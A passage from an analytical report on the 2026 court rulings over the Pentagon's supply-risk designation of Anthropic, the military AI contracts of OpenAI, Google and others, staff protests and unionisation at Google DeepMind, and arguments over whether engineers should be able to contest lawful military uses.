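The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were "noble" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The lack of a remote switch didn't help Anthropic either, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department could not be expected to keep using old versions for ever. On this reading, a trained refusal can count as manipulation even if the supplier tells the customer about it in advance.

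The majority rejected Anthropic's remaining arguments as well:

- **Milder measures.** Hegseth could make "a clean break" and did not have to examine every possible use of Claude by every contractor.
- **Notice.** The department needed to act quickly, so it could hear Anthropic afterwards. It sent its supporting materials on 19 March and rejected the company's objections on 3 June. Any earlier mistake was harmless.
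- **Free speech.** The Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but the department excluded the company for refusing a contract term it considered essential.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from surrounding words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", so it covers only deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She did not think Congress meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. At the oral argument in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

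I find Henderson's reading more natural, because a list that begins with sabotage and malice is an odd place to put ordinary contract enforcement. But the majority's reading has some support in the text. Section 3252 uses the word "adversary", whereas the 2018 act uses "any person", which suggests that Congress wanted the later law to reach further. The majority relied on such differences when it said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252.

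The two courts' views of the free-speech claim are much harder to reconcile. They considered largely the same events and the same memorandum but disagreed about why the department acted. Michael's complaints about the press weaken the majority's view, just as Hegseth's ultimatum weakens Lin's. The majority was also deciding a narrower question, because only Lin was reviewing Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, the strongest signs of a wish to punish.

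### Where the cases stand

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary (and others) over all contractors", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing might not change the result.

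In California, the government appealed the March injunction but did not ask for an emergency suspension. The two sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The losing side in either case may still go to the Supreme Court.

For now, the rulings give Anthropic a partial victory. Lin's judgment removes the government-wide ban, the ban on commercial dealings and the designation under section 3252. The designation under the 2018 act remains, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Other agencies may buy Claude, and military suppliers may use it for unrelated business.

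### What the rulings mean for staff

Neither ruling gives an employee a right to report a concern or refuse an instruction. The First Amendment restrains the government, so if Anthropic fired an engineer for objecting, the engineer could not use Lin's reasoning against the company. The two procurement laws cover only purchasing. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would only confirm that its management may keep a safeguard, and management could still drop it.

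The rulings affect how much business an employer may lose by backing an employee who objects. Before 2026, a company that refused a government client's request could reasonably expect to lose that contract at worst. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, it can also lose its work as a subcontractor on other companies' military contracts. Anthropic could absorb that loss because most of its customers are outside defence, but a small company that depends on defence work might not survive it. Thirty-eight employees of AI companies warned Lin in a brief supporting Anthropic that the government's measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

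Suppose that in the filter example the engineer refuses to raise the cut-off from 60 to 95, and the intelligence agency threatens to have the company designated under the 2018 act. Under the majority's definitions, the filter alone could be enough for designation, because the company controls it and it denies the agency a function. Management would have its strongest defense in variant A, where the profiling is illegal and so isn't covered by a demand for "any lawful use", but it may not know that the agency lacked a court order. In variants B and C the profiling is lawful, so management would be in Anthropic's position, and it could avoid the risk of designation by giving the task to a different engineer.

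## What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed to, and how staff responded

The Pentagon found other suppliers when Anthropic refused its terms. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI have agreed to let the Pentagon use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms. OpenAI has published extracts from its contract. Outsiders know Google's terms only through a leak, and xAI's remain almost entirely secret.

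### OpenAI's classified agreement

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic for prototypes of military AI tools. The Intercept sued for the contract documents under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the companies agreed to brief officials on their models, run simulated exercises with them, and refine the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. In return they could receive briefings on military missions and threats.

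OpenAI extended its contract to classified networks on 27 February 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the deal late that night. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* noted that Altman said the deal included the same two conditions for which the government had just blacklisted Anthropic. Altman had told staff in a memo that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, and about 70 employees had signed an open letter of solidarity with Anthropic, according to 3DTested.

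OpenAI lists three uses it will not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. Its argument about weapons relies heavily on the contract supplying models only through the cloud, because OpenAI reasons that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This reasoning is sensible for a drone that has to work without a connection, but weaker for a cloud model that suggests targets to officers who approve them within seconds.

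Nolan reports that the deal provoked dissent among OpenAI's staff and a customer boycott of ChatGPT, and that at least one senior employee resigned. Altman publicly apologized for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic". On 2 March OpenAI and the department added the stronger surveillance wording. OpenAI also announced that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services. OpenAI says the department "affirmed" this, but the contract language OpenAI quotes contains no such clause.

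The amendment would help an OpenAI engineer in variant B of the filter example if the people being profiled were Americans. The agency can legally buy their location records, but the department has accepted that the contract prohibits deliberately tracking US persons with purchased data. The engineer could therefore cite the contract as well as the company's public promises when objecting, but only if someone had told the engineer what the agency was doing.

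### The request for fewer refusals

One of the released documents defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) covers the dispute over whether OpenAI agreed to supply them. OpenAI says that the department proposed the phrase in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A department spokesperson said the phrase is not in any active contract with the company.

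There are some reasons to doubt this. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A separate page shows that OpenAI and the government signed a version with the same number, P00003, on 6 February. The government's lawyer confirmed that the disputed document was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. The lawyer promised to supply the correct version but gave no date. The 27 February contract has the same heading about refining mission models, but everything beneath it is redacted.

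Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would refuse less. This is better evidence of a government seeking changes to a model's training than anything in the Anthropic case, where the dispute was mostly about contract terms. It is weaker evidence of pressure, because if OpenAI did reject the phrase, it still kept its contract. However, OpenAI also accepted the "all lawful purposes" term that Anthropic had turned down.

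Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also have had a narrower purpose. The consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to help prioritize targets for drone strikes, and a military customer might reasonably want a model that discusses such things. The document does not list the requests the Pentagon wanted answered.

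Either way, engineers would have had to do the work. The 27 February contract also lets OpenAI's embedded engineers work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands (the headquarters that run US military operations). Officers there might tell an engineer directly about refusals that hindered their work. The released papers include no instruction to an individual engineer.

### Google's pledge and its new contract

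Google once had a public rule against much of this work. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which analyzed drone footage to help the Pentagon select targets, and several resigned. After letting the contract lapse, Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons and any surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

Google removed those pledges in February 2025. According to The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026), Google said its policies had to evolve to help democratically elected governments keep up in the global AI competition. In December 2025, the Pentagon announced that Gemini would be the first model on its GenAI.mil platform.

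The classified agreement followed in April 2026. The Information broke the story, citing one person familiar with the matter, according to the Reuters text in The Jerusalem Post. These are the main terms it reported:

- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
- Google must "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request", in the wording quoted by 9to5Google.
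- Mass surveillance at home and autonomous weapons that lack proper human supervision are uses the system "is not intended for".
- Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", as eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* also reports.

A source confirmed the "all lawful use" term to Axios, but Axios cited only The Information for the term on safety settings. Google did not address the safety settings term in its public statement. It said it was committed to a "consensus" that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight, which is close to the wording of the third term.

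Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Nolan that Google has to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. That is a natural reading of the reported words, though "assist in adjusting" might mean only that Google must help configure its product. The answer may depend on unpublished clauses. Bullock also thought OpenAI's contract gave some guarantee against domestic surveillance that Google's lacked, but he cautioned that OpenAI had released only part of the contract and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

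Google may have loosened some safeguards before it signed. In an internal message in February, DeepMind research scientist Alex Turner cited press reports that Google had already "removed some model-level restrictions" for the Pentagon's unclassified work. Turner later published the message in his account of leaving the company. He was repeating what he had read, so the message does not corroborate the reports.

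### The campaign inside Google

In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes a campaign aimed at a handful of powerful people. In January, after federal immigration officers killed two people, he began trying to stop Google from selling cloud services to the agencies involved. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, he turned to trying to prevent a military deal. He doubted that sit-ins, strikes or mass resignations would work, because executives had prepared for them. A threat to leave by a few researchers Google could not replace seemed more promising to him.

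Turner most wanted help from Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-lead of Gemini, who had signed a 2018 pledge never to support killer robots. About 250 colleagues signed a petition to Dean within a day or two. In March, Dean signed a brief by AI professionals supporting Anthropic in court. Turner also asked Dean to use his position to stop Google's own deal, but does not think Dean did so.

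Turner also wrote a 25-page counteroffer with contract language and oversight mechanisms. He sent it to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to policy staff. Relatively junior staff reviewed it, but senior staff never got back to him, Turner wrote in Transformer. He learned of the signed deal at 11:45 one night from a group on the messaging app Signal. Google had not announced it internally, he says, and senior managers had insisted that the company would not sign. Turner then resigned.

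This account comes from one participant, who is openly angry with several of the people in it, but an anonymous DeepMind researcher described similar secrecy to Nolan. The researcher said that many staff did not know about the contract, and that the closest thing to an answer was a memo on "responsible AI" and military partnerships that never explicitly acknowledged the agreement.

Other staff signed an open letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. More than 560 employees had signed when it came out, hours before The Information's story, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The total soon passed 600 and later reached about 1,000, by the anonymous researcher's count. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that about 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly. The signatories asked Google to reject all classified work, arguing that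 nothing else could guarantee it would avoid the harms they described. This demand left little room for a compromise like Turner's, but it addressed the difficulty of monitoring classified use.

The letter probably came too late because, according to Tom's Hardware, Google amended its contract on the Monday, the day before the story broke. Google's management told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military.

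Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind research engineer who had complained of being told to trust leadership, stopped working after the deal became public. She used sick leave and holiday until she formally resigned on 20 October, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). Her job had been to make electricity grids more efficient. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her objection to technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". The BBC also found several DeepMind workers who opposed the company's military work, some of whom had recently resigned, according to *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026).

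### Google's contracts with Israel

Liguori's opposition had started with Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon won from Israel's government in 2021. Breese reports that the contract bars both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. If so, Google gave up one of the usual ways to enforce a usage policy. Google has said that the work does not involve highly sensitive or classified military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence.

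Employees held sit-ins at Google offices in April 2024 to demand an end to the work. Google fired more than 50 workers after the sit-ins that month, according to a group representing them. The Washington Post does not suggest that any of them had refused a technical assignment.

In August 2025, a former employee filed a confidential complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The Post reviewed the complaint and the internal documents attached to it. They describe a support request that Google's cloud division received in July 2024 from someone with an Israel Defense Forces email address. The sender wanted Gemini to identify drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers more reliably in aerial video. Google staff made suggestions and ran tests. The sender's name matched that of an employee at CloudEx, an Israeli firm that the complaint calls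 a military contractor.

The former employee argues in the complaint that Google misled investors by doing what it had told them it would not do. Google still had its weapons and surveillance pledges in 2024 and had repeated them in its SEC filings. The complaint therefore does not depend on showing that the video analysis was illegal. The case resembles variant B, in which a lawful use contradicts a published policy, although nobody is alleged to have weakened a safeguard for CloudEx.

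Google replied that it had given standard help-desk information to an account that spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI products, too little for "any meaningful usage". But the Post found that one Google video service charges 15 cents a minute to track objects after the first 1,000 free minutes, so $200 would pay for about 22 more hours of footage. The price of Gemini may have been different. The complaint cites no specific evidence for its claim that the work was connected with operations in Gaza. According to the documents, Google's staff did help someone with a military email address find soldiers in aerial video. Whether that broke the principles is disputed. The SEC declined to comment, and a complaint does not automatically lead to an investigation.

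In Britain, a DeepMind engineer has brought an employment claim over a protest. He left flyers reading "Google provides military AI to forces committing genocide" around the London offices and emailed colleagues about the abandoned weapons pledge. He argues that this was whistleblowing and that Google discriminated against his beliefs, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. He says Google dismissed him, but Google disputes his account and says he resigned.

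### The union drive at DeepMind

Staff at DeepMind's London office are also trying to get a formal say through a union. In May 2026 they asked Google to recognize the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Computer Weekly reports that 98% of CWU members at DeepMind who voted backed the request. That figure does not measure opinion across the office, and a company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that employees in general had not voted on unionizing.

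The organizers wanted Google to stop Israel and the US military from using its AI and to restore the 2018 pledge, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. A CWU official complained that Google had sent human resources staff who treated the talks as a "box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith.

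On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that handles such disputes, for a ballot of about 1,000 staff (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). By 1 December, Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) described a vote among 1,200 staff as imminent.

The organizers told Steinhorn that they want a right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds, including technology that would let governments kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance. They say management's legal position is that a union may negotiate about pay, hours and holidays but not about which contracts staff work on. If management is right, the unions could win the ballot and still have no power to negotiate for this right. A right to refuse would matter more to the engineer in the filter example than another petition, because it would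 apply to an individual task.

### Microsoft and xAI

Microsoft is the clearest case of a company withdrawing a service from a military customer. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Israel was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone-call data from large-scale surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened an internal inquiry. The Washington Post reports that in September Microsoft cut off a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense from some of its cloud services, citing terms of service that prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

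Microsoft enforced an existing rule against one customer, but stayed in Israel and kept at least some of its government business there. The reported Nimbus terms would make it difficult for Google to do the same. Microsoft had also sold the services without stopping the surveillance, which it investigated only after a newspaper exposed it. Although Microsoft acted on one of the protesters' concerns, it has also fired some of the workers who raised such concerns, following protests at its campus near Seattle.

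Much less is known about xAI. It signed one of the $200 million prototype contracts and later agreed to lawful use on classified networks. OpenAI's February contract has a fully redacted section on "System Oversight". The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received on Google or xAI, but the government had not yet released either company's classified contract, which may contain one.

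### What followed the protests

Project Maven is the best example of staff getting what they asked for, since Google gave up the contract they had objected to and adopted a written rule. But the petition, the resignations, the bad publicity and the cloud engineers' refusal to build an air gap all came at around the same time, so Google's executives may have responded to any of these, or to a fear of losing recruits.

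The same methods achieved much less in 2026, when conditions differed in ways that signature counts don't show. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power and that Google had made organizing harder by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Google's rivals had also accepted the Pentagon's terms by then, and would probably have taken the work if Google had refused it. Executives had just seen the government punish Anthropic.

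OpenAI amended its contract within days of the backlash, but customers and journalists were complaining at the same time as staff. The department also had its own reason to accept clearer wording, since it said it did not intend to use OpenAI's tools for domestic surveillance. At Microsoft, the order of events suggests that the Guardian's reporting mattered most. Employees' protests may have made executives take the report more seriously, or the company might have enforced its terms even without the protests.

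Companies sometimes pull out of military work without a public protest. Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms in February 2026, after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's account, as reported by Tom's Hardware. Turner was beginning his campaign at about that time, but he does not claim credit for the withdrawal in his account of these months.

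The link between staff action and a concession looks strongest in a dispute over criticism of Google. When Liguori resigned, she published the clause in DeepMind's employment agreements that banned disparaging Google for life. About two weeks later, an executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce it against former employees who criticized the company. Liguori's complaint was specific, embarrassing to Google and easy to settle. The union drive may also have helped. The concession did not change any military contract.

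In November, during the DeepMind campaign, Google opened its UK offices to recruiters from another union, Prospect. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a new law that had given unions a right to enter workplaces, so the timing alone doesn't show that the campaign prompted it.

It is just as hard to prove that a protest had no effect. Turner thinks he may have made the Pentagon more hesitant about the deal. If so, the effect was temporary and outsiders could not see it. Dean had left Google by August. Turner welcomed the departure but acknowledges that no public information connects it to the Pentagon contract.

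## Should staff be able to contest uses the law allows?

In their letters to management, employees at Google and OpenAI asked for stricter limits than the law sets. In variants B and C of the filter example, the agency's profiling is lawful too. Whether employees should be able to contest such uses is a moral and political question, and people usually answer it with one of two arguments.

Defence officials and executives tend to argue from democratic authority:

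1. Elected governments answer to voters for how they use force.
2. The law already limits what those governments may do.
3. A supplier's staff have no mandate from voters and don't know enough about military operations.
4. Staff should therefore build what is lawful or leave.

Staff who object tend to argue from what they know and what they help to do:

1. The law lags behind what new technology makes possible.
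2. Engineers see failures that other people can't.
3. People who build a tool share responsibility for the harm they could foresee.
4. Staff should therefore be able to object to a lawful use without losing their jobs.

### Democratic authority

Pete Hegseth argued that the government, not the vendor, should determine lawful military use, according to Tech Policy Press. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, wants such decisions left "in the hands of the people" and says that anyone who expects a defence company to be more selective about its customers than the law requires wants a "corporatocracy" (Fortune, 2026). *Big Tech wants the final say in national security. That's a problem*, an op-ed from the America First Policy Institute, also argues that power over military technology should belong to people who are accountable to the public.

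Voters can hold officials to account only for what they know about, and they know little about classified work. Courts, congressional committees and inspectors general do oversee that work on the public's behalf, as Luckey's side can point out, but they often need an insider to tell them where to look. Luckey's argument also applies only to elected governments. It gave Google's engineers no reason to build a censored search engine for China, and it is weaker in variant C, because the foreigners in the agency's files have no vote.

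In variant B no statute stops the agency from buying location records and analysing them, though many of the people in those records would object if they knew. Luckey would presumably answer that voters can elect a legislature to change the law. If every supplier adds its own limits, the military has to work under many different sets of rules that no legislature passed. Tech Policy Press describes the Anthropic dispute more simply, as a disagreement over procurement in which the military decides what to buy and companies decide what to sell. On that view a company's limit is a feature of one product, which is fair as long as the government can buy a different one.

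Staff have no mandate, but they would need one only to decide for the public, not to criticize a decision or decline to take part in it. It is also unclear whether the public wants the military to decide alone. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 US adults in February 2026 for ITIF, a technology policy think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 53% would let AI companies restrict military uses and 29% wanted the military to have full access. In Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use*, 42% of voters said the company should decide how the military uses its technology, 23% preferred a compromise, and 17% said the military should be able to use the technology regardless.

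Luckey could fairly say that polls, unlike elections, don't confer authority. Both polls also asked about companies, and people who trust a company to set limits may not trust its engineers to do so. The public may not even distinguish between military uses in the way that staff's proposed limits do. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study in nine countries, measured how appropriate people found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to identifying targets for air strikes. Answers about lethal and non-lethal uses were highly correlated, which suggests that a general attitude to military AI explains much of what people think about any single use.

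The point about information is stronger. In variant C, the engineer has seen the model merge the records of people who share a name, but doesn't know whether the agency's analysts check every match before anyone acts on it. However, it is a little unfair for a client to withhold information from an engineer and then dismiss the objection as uninformed. The client also lacks information that the engineer has.

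The remaining argument is that staff should either build what they are asked to build or leave. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven, told Fortune that people who work on a general-purpose technology did not necessarily expect to end up working for a defence contractor. An employer can reply that it never promised the work would stay the same. That is a good reason not to pay someone who refuses to work, but a poor reply to someone who wants to point out a problem and then get on with the job. If everyone with doubts leaves, the company also loses the people most likely to notice when something is wrong.

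### Knowledge and responsibility

The claim that law lags behind technology is easiest to defend for surveillance. Legislators who allowed agencies to buy commercial data probably did not foresee a system that could read all of it and write a file on each person. Existing controls on military AI may also be weak. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, calls the Biden administration's rules on AI risk inadequate and warns that the Trump administration may weaken them further. Fortune (2026) reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon deal, citing domestic surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization.

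Even if legislators should be the ones to fill gaps in the law, they need to learn that a gap exists, and objections from inside companies are one way for them to find out. Sometimes, though, legislators have considered a practice and chosen to leave it legal, and an engineer who calls that a gap is just disagreeing with them. During the Anthropic dispute, more than 30 former senior defence officials and technology policy leaders asked Congress to examine the Pentagon's threat to designate the company, according to Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs' guardrails from government overreach*. Their letter fits the argument from democratic authority quite well, since they wanted elected representatives to exercise oversight.

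Engineers' technical knowledge gives them a reason to speak about some things but not others. The engineer in variant C can say how often the model confuses two people. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on what analysts do with the files and how many mistakes they made before they had the model, and the agency knows more about both. So the engineer's knowledge is a good reason for the agency to hear the warning, but it doesn't show that the agency should stop. Technical knowledge gives even less support to staff who object that a particular war is unjust. They may be right, but being engineers doesn't make them more likely to be.

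Those staff have to rely on the claim about responsibility. In the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided", quoted by The Decoder, Google and OpenAI employees objected to the use of "our models" for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing. The letter eventually collected nearly 900 signatures, by Fortune's count. Many AI researchers accept some responsibility of this kind. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that two thirds thought an AI system's creators should answer for its effects.

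An engineer may reply that the harm is too many steps away. Someone improves a general model, someone else adapts it, a client buys it, and an officer decides what to do with the output. Distance reduces responsibility, especially when the engineer can't predict the use. But it does so less in the filter example, where the engineer makes the change for one named client and a known purpose.

Responsibility for foreseeable harm can also be a reason not to refuse. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, wrote in 2020 that companies have "a duty to give" the people whom a country puts in harm's way "what they need to do their job". If a better tool would have saved soldiers or prevented a strike on the wrong house, the people who withheld it also bear some responsibility. An objector therefore has to compare the likely effects of refusing and complying, often knowing little about either.

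### Guidance from professional codes

Professional codes give engineers some moral guidance on uses the law allows. The Association for Computing Machinery's code (ACM 2018) tells members to avoid harm, which it defines as negative consequences, "especially when those consequences are significant and unjust". It does not rule out weapons, but the people responsible for a system meant to cause harm must make sure that the harm is ethically justified. The code also says that all people are stakeholders in computing, so an engineer can't ignore people in other countries.

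The code's privacy rules fit the filter example well. In variant B, the agency bought data that people had given to apps or shops for other reasons, and the code says nobody should reuse personal information for a new purpose without consent. In variant C, the problem comes from merging records, and the code says to take special care when merging data collections.

The code says members who see signs of a risk have a duty to report it, and if their leaders do nothing, it "may be necessary to 'blow the whistle'". It warns that misguided reports can also do harm. It advises members to challenge an unethical rule through existing channels before they consider breaking it, and says those who break it must accept responsibility. The IEEE, the main society for electrical engineers, had a shorter code in 2017 that told members to hold public safety, health and welfare paramount and to disclose dangers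 promptly (NCEES, *U.S. Codes of Ethics handout 2019*, 2019).

Under the codes written by private engineering societies, an engineer who sees a danger should tell somebody, and following instructions doesn't discharge this duty. The codes don't specify which military uses are acceptable. Officials can rightly object that such a code has no more democratic authority than a company's usage policy, and that "the welfare of the public" surely includes national defence.

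### "Someone else will do it"

Engineers who take on work they dislike often say that it would go ahead without them. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla et al., 2026) surveyed computer science students and recent graduates about their job searches and found that they commonly gave this justification for applying to companies whose activities worried them.

In the case of Project Maven, Google's staff may have kept their own company out of weapons work for some years, but they did not stop the work. The Pentagon's reliance on drone surveillance has increased since Google gave up the contract, as Fortune (2026) points out. Other technology giants competed for defence contracts, and Google itself later returned with a new public sector division, according to *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025).

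The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known reply in 1973. He imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological warfare but is offered a job researching it. If George declines, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more zealously. If only results matter, George should apparently accept. Williams thought this reasoning overlooked the special responsibility each of us has for our own actions, as opposed to other people's. His example explains why a person might reasonably refuse even when refusing changes nothing, but it doesn't show that an employer has to keep paying someone who refuses.

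There is also a practical reply, which applies to speaking up but not to refusing. A warning can be useful even if somebody else makes the change the next morning. Another engineer can easily raise the cut-off in variant C but may never have seen the model merge two people's records. If the first engineer says nothing, the agency may never learn of the problem.

Military buyers, by contrast, worry that a supplier will be hard to replace. An army that has trained its people and built its plans around a tool is in trouble if the supplier withdraws it. Even if no staff revolt ever happens, a buyer that fears one has to pay for a backup, build its own system, or choose a supplier whose employees don't object.

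The worry that an objector could cripple a military operation is hard to reconcile with the claim that someone else will do the work. If other engineers and companies can readily take over, a refusal does the military little harm. The two claims can both be partly true because replacement takes time. The Pentagon allowed months for removing Anthropic's products, even though it had other suppliers.

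The harm an objection can do therefore depends heavily on its timing. An objection before a company signs a contract does the military almost no harm, because it can buy elsewhere, whereas a withdrawal in the middle of an operation could lead to deaths. A company can avoid much of this problem by hearing objections early and promising continued service, or an orderly handover, once the client depends on it.

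### Surveys of attitudes to defence work

Petitions attract people who feel strongly, so signature counts don't measure what staff in general think. Surveys are better, though the most recent one covers people at the start of their careers. Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 people in Canada and the United States, 90 of whom were in their fourth year of study or had recently graduated. Of those 90, 48% had no concern about military use of their labour and 30% were concerned or strongly concerned. The group estimated that only 17% of their field shared such concerns. If working engineers underestimate their colleagues' concern in the same way, some may keep quiet because they wrongly believe few others share their concerns. The sample is too small to represent computer science students, let alone AI engineers.

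The larger surveys of professionals were conducted before 2025 and before the Pentagon began to demand "any lawful use", so they are useful mainly as history. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey of 160 AI professionals at US companies, conducted from March to May 2020. About 38% felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Defense Department, nearly 40% were neutral, and less than a quarter felt negative.

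Respondents' willingness to work on a project depended heavily on its purpose. Aiken and colleagues gave them different descriptions of a contract that their employer might bid for. Of those who read about US disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on it, compared with 42% of those who read about augmented reality headsets for US soldiers in combat. Each group had only about 20 people, so the percentages are imprecise, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

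The research organization RAND surveyed 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021. According to ExecutiveGov (2022), at least a third of those at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI, yet nearly 90% of all participants thought military force was justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies. CSET, a Georgetown University centre, adds that 71% of RAND's respondents were uncomfortable with AI that uses lethal force unsupervised. Many of these engineers evidently accepted the military's purpose but worried about a particular way of using the technology.

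O'Donovan and colleagues analysed answers from 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024 and found much weaker enthusiasm for government funding of military AI than for healthcare or education. However, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organizations, and few of those would have had to build anything for an army.

Response rates were very low, at 4% in the 2020 survey, about 1% in RAND's and 7.6% in the 2024 survey. People with strong views on either side may have been more likely to answer. Still, the surveys consistently found that most professionals do not reject defence work as such and that many care about what it is for.

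Aiken and colleagues also asked what respondents would do if their employer bid for the contract. Those who objected most often chose to avoid the project or tell a superior. Very few would have resigned, or protested or spoken out in public. Most objectors wanted to say something or work on something else, not to stop their employer.

### Voice and veto

Voice is the ability to object to a decision, have someone with authority consider the objection, and keep one's job. A veto is the power to stop the work. The arguments for democratic authority are mostly arguments against vetoes. The Washington Times (2026) described the Anthropic dispute as a question of whether a contractor should retain "veto power" over how the military uses its products. Luckey worried about executives controlling foreign policy. An engineer who objects to a manager, is overruled and then makes the change does not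 have either kind of control.

The other objections are also much weaker against voice. Staff don't need a mandate to give an opinion. If they lack information, someone who has it can correct them. Dissent inside the company doesn't interrupt service to soldiers.

From the military's point of view, letting staff voice objections carries some risk, because they may persuade their company to refuse. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reported that during the Anthropic dispute, a coalition of unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft urged the companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands. But the decision remained with management, which may listen to its staff just as it listens to its customers. If the government thinks companies shouldn't be free to refuse, it should make that case about companies,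 not about the employees who advise them.

Officials may resist even advice if it comes from the supplier. OpenAI wanted researchers with security clearances to follow how the government used its models and warn officials about risks. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) predicted that the Pentagon might see this as too much private influence over critical government work. That worry seems excessive, since the researchers could only give advice and officials who claim the right to decide have good reason to want to know when the system makes mistakes.

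Letting staff object also creates problems for the company. Managers have to read objections, some of which will be mistaken or purely political, and a client may dislike a supplier's staff debating its work. A company can limit these problems by restricting who sees secret details and reopening decisions only when someone brings new evidence. It also needs to give reasons when it rejects an objection. Otherwise staff will decide that speaking up is pointless, as Alex Turner might have concluded when Google's senior staff never answered his counteroffer.

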